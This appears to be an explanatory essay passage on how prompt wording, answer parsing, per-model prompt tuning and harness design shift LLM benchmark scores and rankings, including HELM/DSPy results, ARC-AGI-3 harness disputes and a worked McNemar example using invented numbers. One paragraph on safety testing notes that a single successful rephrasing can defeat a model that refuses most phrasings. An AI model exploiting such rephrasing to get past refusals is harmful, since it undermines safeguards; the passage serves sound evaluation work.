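The last row applies to a company that runs every model itself for a launch announcement, or to a researcher comparing a new method with older ones. It doesn't apply to a public leaderboard, where nobody can choose a rival's prompts. The middle row is closer to what could happen on a leaderboard that lets developers set their own prompts, and two places out of six is still a lot. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most models' published scores were above the median for their prompts. This needn't be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development. Some default prompts had the opposite effect, and several BGE models' published scores were near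 the bottom of their range.

Embedding models don't write answers, so parse failures didn't cause these results. The study is therefore good evidence that wording alone can change a ranking, but weaker evidence about how much wording matters for chat models. None of the six models had more than 0.6 billion parameters.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording, but it can't remove a parsing error that occurs with every prompt. If ten prompts all leave the format open and a model puts a code fence around its answer every time, a strict parser will give it zero on all ten. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, which makes the result look very reliable.

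The average also depends on which prompts are on the list. Forty paraphrases of one instruction will vary less than forty instructions written by forty people, and a model will do better on average if the person writing the list knows which prompts work well with it. A developer who will test several prompts and keep one has little reason to care about the average score of the prompts that failed.

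In safety tests, the average can be the wrong summary. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 39 of 40 phrasings, its average refusal rate is 97.5%, but anyone who wants the answer needs only the one that works. It makes more sense to report the worst result along with the number of phrasings tried, because trying more phrasings can lower the worst result but never raise it. The average is more useful when the test measures an everyday tendency, such as how often a model flatters ordinary users. In both cases, a change of a few points after one rephrasing may be noise, so the evaluator should repeat the original wording to see how much the result varies when the prompt stays the same.

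### Tuning a prompt for each model

The remaining objection to shared prompts is that companies building products on language models usually adjust the prompt to the model, so they want to know how good each model is after that adjustment. HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite, normally uses one fixed prompt per benchmark. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) connected HELM to DSPy, a software library that builds and optimises prompts, and tested four models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine.

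DSPy lays out a prompt as named fields, such as "INPUTS" and "OUTPUT". One version used only this layout, and another added a "REASONING" field so that the model would work through the problem first. Two optimisers then searched for something better. BFRS tries different sets of up to three worked examples, while MIPROv2 searches over both examples and instructions. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks:

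| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| DSPy layout only | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| DSPy layout with reasoning | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| BFRS | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

Aali and colleagues conclude that HELM's fixed prompts underestimate models by about 4 points. They are right, but nearly all of that gap arises because HELM's prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Averaged over the four models, the untuned prompt with a reasoning field gained 3.9 points over HELM's prompt, and the two optimisers each gained 4.1. One better shared prompt would have captured nearly the whole gain without any search. For one medical benchmark, MIPROv2 wrote an instruction that describes a busy emergency room and warns that the patient's life may depend on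 the model's accuracy, but these averages give little evidence that such instructions helped much.

The layout by itself made almost no difference on average, but it changed some individual scores substantially. O3-mini rose from 57.6% to 66.6% on GPQA, and Gemini fell from 84.0% to 77.3% on GSM8K. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of these changes came from formatting.

Taking each model's best result changed the order on three of the seven benchmarks:

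| Benchmark | With HELM's prompt | With each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini 77.1, Claude 76.3 | Claude 80.6, o3-mini 78.4 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 84.0, GPT-4o 81.1 | GPT-4o 90.7, Gemini 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3-mini 34.0, Claude 21.0 | Claude 35.3, o3-mini 34.7 |

Only the GSM8K result is a clear reversal. On MMLU-Pro, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither order is well established. On MedCalc-Bench, the final difference of 0.6 points is too small to be meaningful, but the disappearance of a 13-point gap is a real change. The order of the four models' overall averages didn't change. Aali and colleagues also picked the best of several methods by its score on the test questions, which makes each "best" figure slightly too high.

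*Optimization before Evaluation*, a July 2025 ACL conference paper by researchers from Stanford and the software company SAP, found much larger changes in ranking. They tested five anonymous models on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own tasks, such as extracting data from delivery notes. The optimiser TextGrad rewrote the instructions for each model, using GPT-4o's critiques of the drafts. On the public benchmarks they also tried MIPRO, which adds worked examples.

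They used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings before and after. Five models make ten pairs. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs that stay in the same order minus the number that switch, divided by ten. It is 1 if nothing changes and −1 if the order reverses. With rewritten instructions, τ averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks, equivalent to about six pairs keeping their order and four switching. It ranged from 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant down to −0.40 for answering customers' questions about products. With examples added, τ averaged 0.36 over the three public benchmarks.

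The researchers conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should first optimise the prompt for each candidate. But two nearly equal models switching places changes τ as much as two very different ones doing so. On OpenbookQA, the models already scored very well and optimisation helped little, yet τ was −0.11, so much of the change in ranking must come from small differences in score. The researchers ran each optimisation only once, and some of the switches could have gone the other way in a second run.

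The GSM8K result is also odd. After optimisation, the smaller open model, with 8 billion parameters, beat an open model with 123 billion and three commercial ones. It would be surprising if it were really the best of the five at arithmetic. An optimised prompt also fixed a parsing error on this benchmark, so the new ranking may partly reflect how easily the parser could read each model's output. On the delivery notes, one model returned empty values until it was given the new prompt. These are real improvements for a company that needs a working product, but they distract from the question of which model reasons best.

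Tuning has two general problems, overfitting and unequal budgets. Suppose two models are equally good, and each model's true score is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 10 random prompts will beat the average prompt by about 4.6 points, and the best of 100 by about 7.5. A team that tries 100 prompts on its own model and 10 on a rival's will measure a lead of about 3 points that comes entirely from trying more prompts.

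That calculation assumes the search finds the best prompt. In practice, the search scores prompts on a limited number of questions. The TextGrad runs used 100, and for a model that gets 80% right, the standard error on 100 questions is 4 percentage points. Some prompts will therefore win by chance. If the final test uses new questions, this doesn't inflate the reported score, but the search may have passed over a better prompt.

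An equal budget solves only part of the problem, because twenty-four attempts may be enough for one model and far too few for another, and a critic such as GPT-4o may write prompts that suit some models better than others. Cost also rules out tuning in many studies. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) describes optimising the prompt for each model and dataset as the best choice, but uses standard prompts and leaves the optimisation to future work.

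### The two setups of ARC-AGI-3

Letting each developer choose the whole setup has produced the most visible dispute of 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games with no instructions. A model has to learn the rules and how to win by playing, and it scores best if it needs no more actions than a person. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

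Which model scores best depends on the setup. The standard scores below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the adapted scores come from *Results*, a list published by ARC Prize, the benchmark organisation. The list shows 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, which must be an adapted score because the highest standard score was 81.2%.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
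| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The two setups differ mainly in how much information the model keeps between requests, not in parsing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of Astra, describes them most clearly. Both use a "harness", the software that passes information between a model and a task. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long.

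This had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. With the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. So reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal for this model under the standard harness but very little under the adapted one. Strangely, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately loses less when the harness discards private reasoning, but ARC Prize didn't test this.

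OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that the company's models are trained to keep their private reasoning, and also keep it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The harness discarded that reasoning and cut off the start of long conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

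OpenAI's objection is reasonable, and it applies to shared prompts too. An identical interface isn't equal treatment if some models learned to work with a different one. But once each company supplies its own memory system, the benchmark compares memory systems as well as models. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The ARC Prize testing policy describes them as answers to different questions and says each result will be labeled. This seems right, because a customer who will use the model with its memory features should look at the adapted score, while a researcher who wants to know whether a model can decide for itself what to remember should look at the standard one.

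The labels matter because it's easy to compare scores from different setups by accident. ARC Prize's list puts GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard harness, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, from the adapted one. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gave the harness too much credit. Similar features had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and tripling 7.8%, or the 13.3% it scored on the public games, gives 40% at most, so the newer model must account for much of the rest.

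More elaborate software can raise scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games. Some of that gain came from rerunning games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and keeping the better result, which can only raise the score. Their 99% result combines Claude Opus 4.8 with reruns by Claude Fable 5, so it isn't a score for either model alone.

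Averaging over prompts is also very expensive on benchmarks like this one. GPT-6 Astra's run at the highest effort on the standard harness cost $26,098, so forty prompts would cost over a million dollars for one model. ARC Prize uses a single run.

### A worked comparison of two models

For benchmarks that are cheaper to run, an evaluator can report results under several of these choices instead of relying on one. In an example with invented numbers, models A and B answer the same 500 questions with each of two prompts. The plain prompt contains only the question, while the full prompt adds advice on the task and specifies a format for the final answer. Two parsers then extract the answers. The strict parser accepts only the specified format. The lenient parser reads every common format, and people have checked it on a random sample of outputs.

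A third, format-only prompt leaves out the advice.

| Model and prompt | Parse failures, strict | Score, strict | Score, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 38.0 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
| A, format-only | 1.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| A, full | 1.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| B, plain | 1.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| B, format-only | 0.6 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| B, full | 0.6 | 76.0 | 76.4 |

The evaluator should publish every raw output, along with the prompts, token limits, parser code and parse failure rates. ARC Prize sets a good example by publishing outputs, costs and scores for individual tasks on its older benchmarks, and game recordings for ARC-AGI-3. Without the outputs, a reader can only use the bound for unread answers, which places A's accuracy with the plain prompt between 48% and 86%.

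Anyone who has the outputs can score them again. The full prompt raises A's strict score by 31 points but its lenient score by only 6, so 25 points are format gain. The format-only prompt produces 26.4 of the 31 points. Under the lenient parser, the full prompt scores 5 points higher than the format-only one, which is the best estimate of what the advice adds for A. That difference could still be noise, so it needs a statistical test.

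Because A answered the same questions both times, the evaluator should use a paired test. McNemar's test ignores the questions that A got right with both prompts or wrong with both, since these can't show which prompt is better. Let *b* be the number that A got right only with the full prompt, and *c* the number it got right only with the format-only prompt. If the prompts were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

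χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p below 0.05. (For small counts it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.) Suppose *b* is 60 and *c* is 35. The difference of 25 questions is the 5 points in the table, and χ² is 625/95, or 6.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The advice probably does help A. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give p = 0.06, because it wouldn't take account of how many questions A answered the same way both times.

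B's lenient score fell by 0.6 points with the same advice, which is far from significant. To find out whether the advice helps A more than B, the evaluator has to test the difference between the two gains, which is 5.6 points. It isn't enough that A's gain is significant and B's change isn't, because B's true gain might be a few points too. If 33 of B's answers became right and 36 became wrong, and the changes in the two models are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 10.6 points. So the advice probably does help A more than B, but the difference could be very small.

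Last, the evaluator reports the ranking under each choice:

| Comparison | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, strict parser | 48.0 | 76.0 | B by 28.0 |
| Plain prompt, lenient parser | 74.0 | 77.0 | B by 3.0 |
| Full prompt, strict parser | 79.0 | 76.0 | A by 3.0 |
| Full prompt, lenient parser | 80.0 | 76.4 | A by 3.6 |
| Average of both prompts, lenient parser | 77.0 | 76.7 | A by 0.3 |
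| Each model's better prompt, lenient parser | 80.0 | 77.0 | A by 3.0 |

The row with each model's better prompt slightly overstates performance, because the evaluator picked the prompts using the same 500 questions. The evaluator should pick them using different questions. The evaluator should also decide in advance which row is the main result, because with six rows to choose from, it is easy to find support for almost any preference.

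McNemar's test can also compare models. Suppose that, with the full prompt and the lenient parser, A alone is right on 58 questions and B alone on 40. Then χ² is 324/98, or 3.3, and p is about 0.07, so even A's largest lead may be due to chance. If the true difference is 3.6 points and the models disagree this often, the evaluator would need about 1,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.
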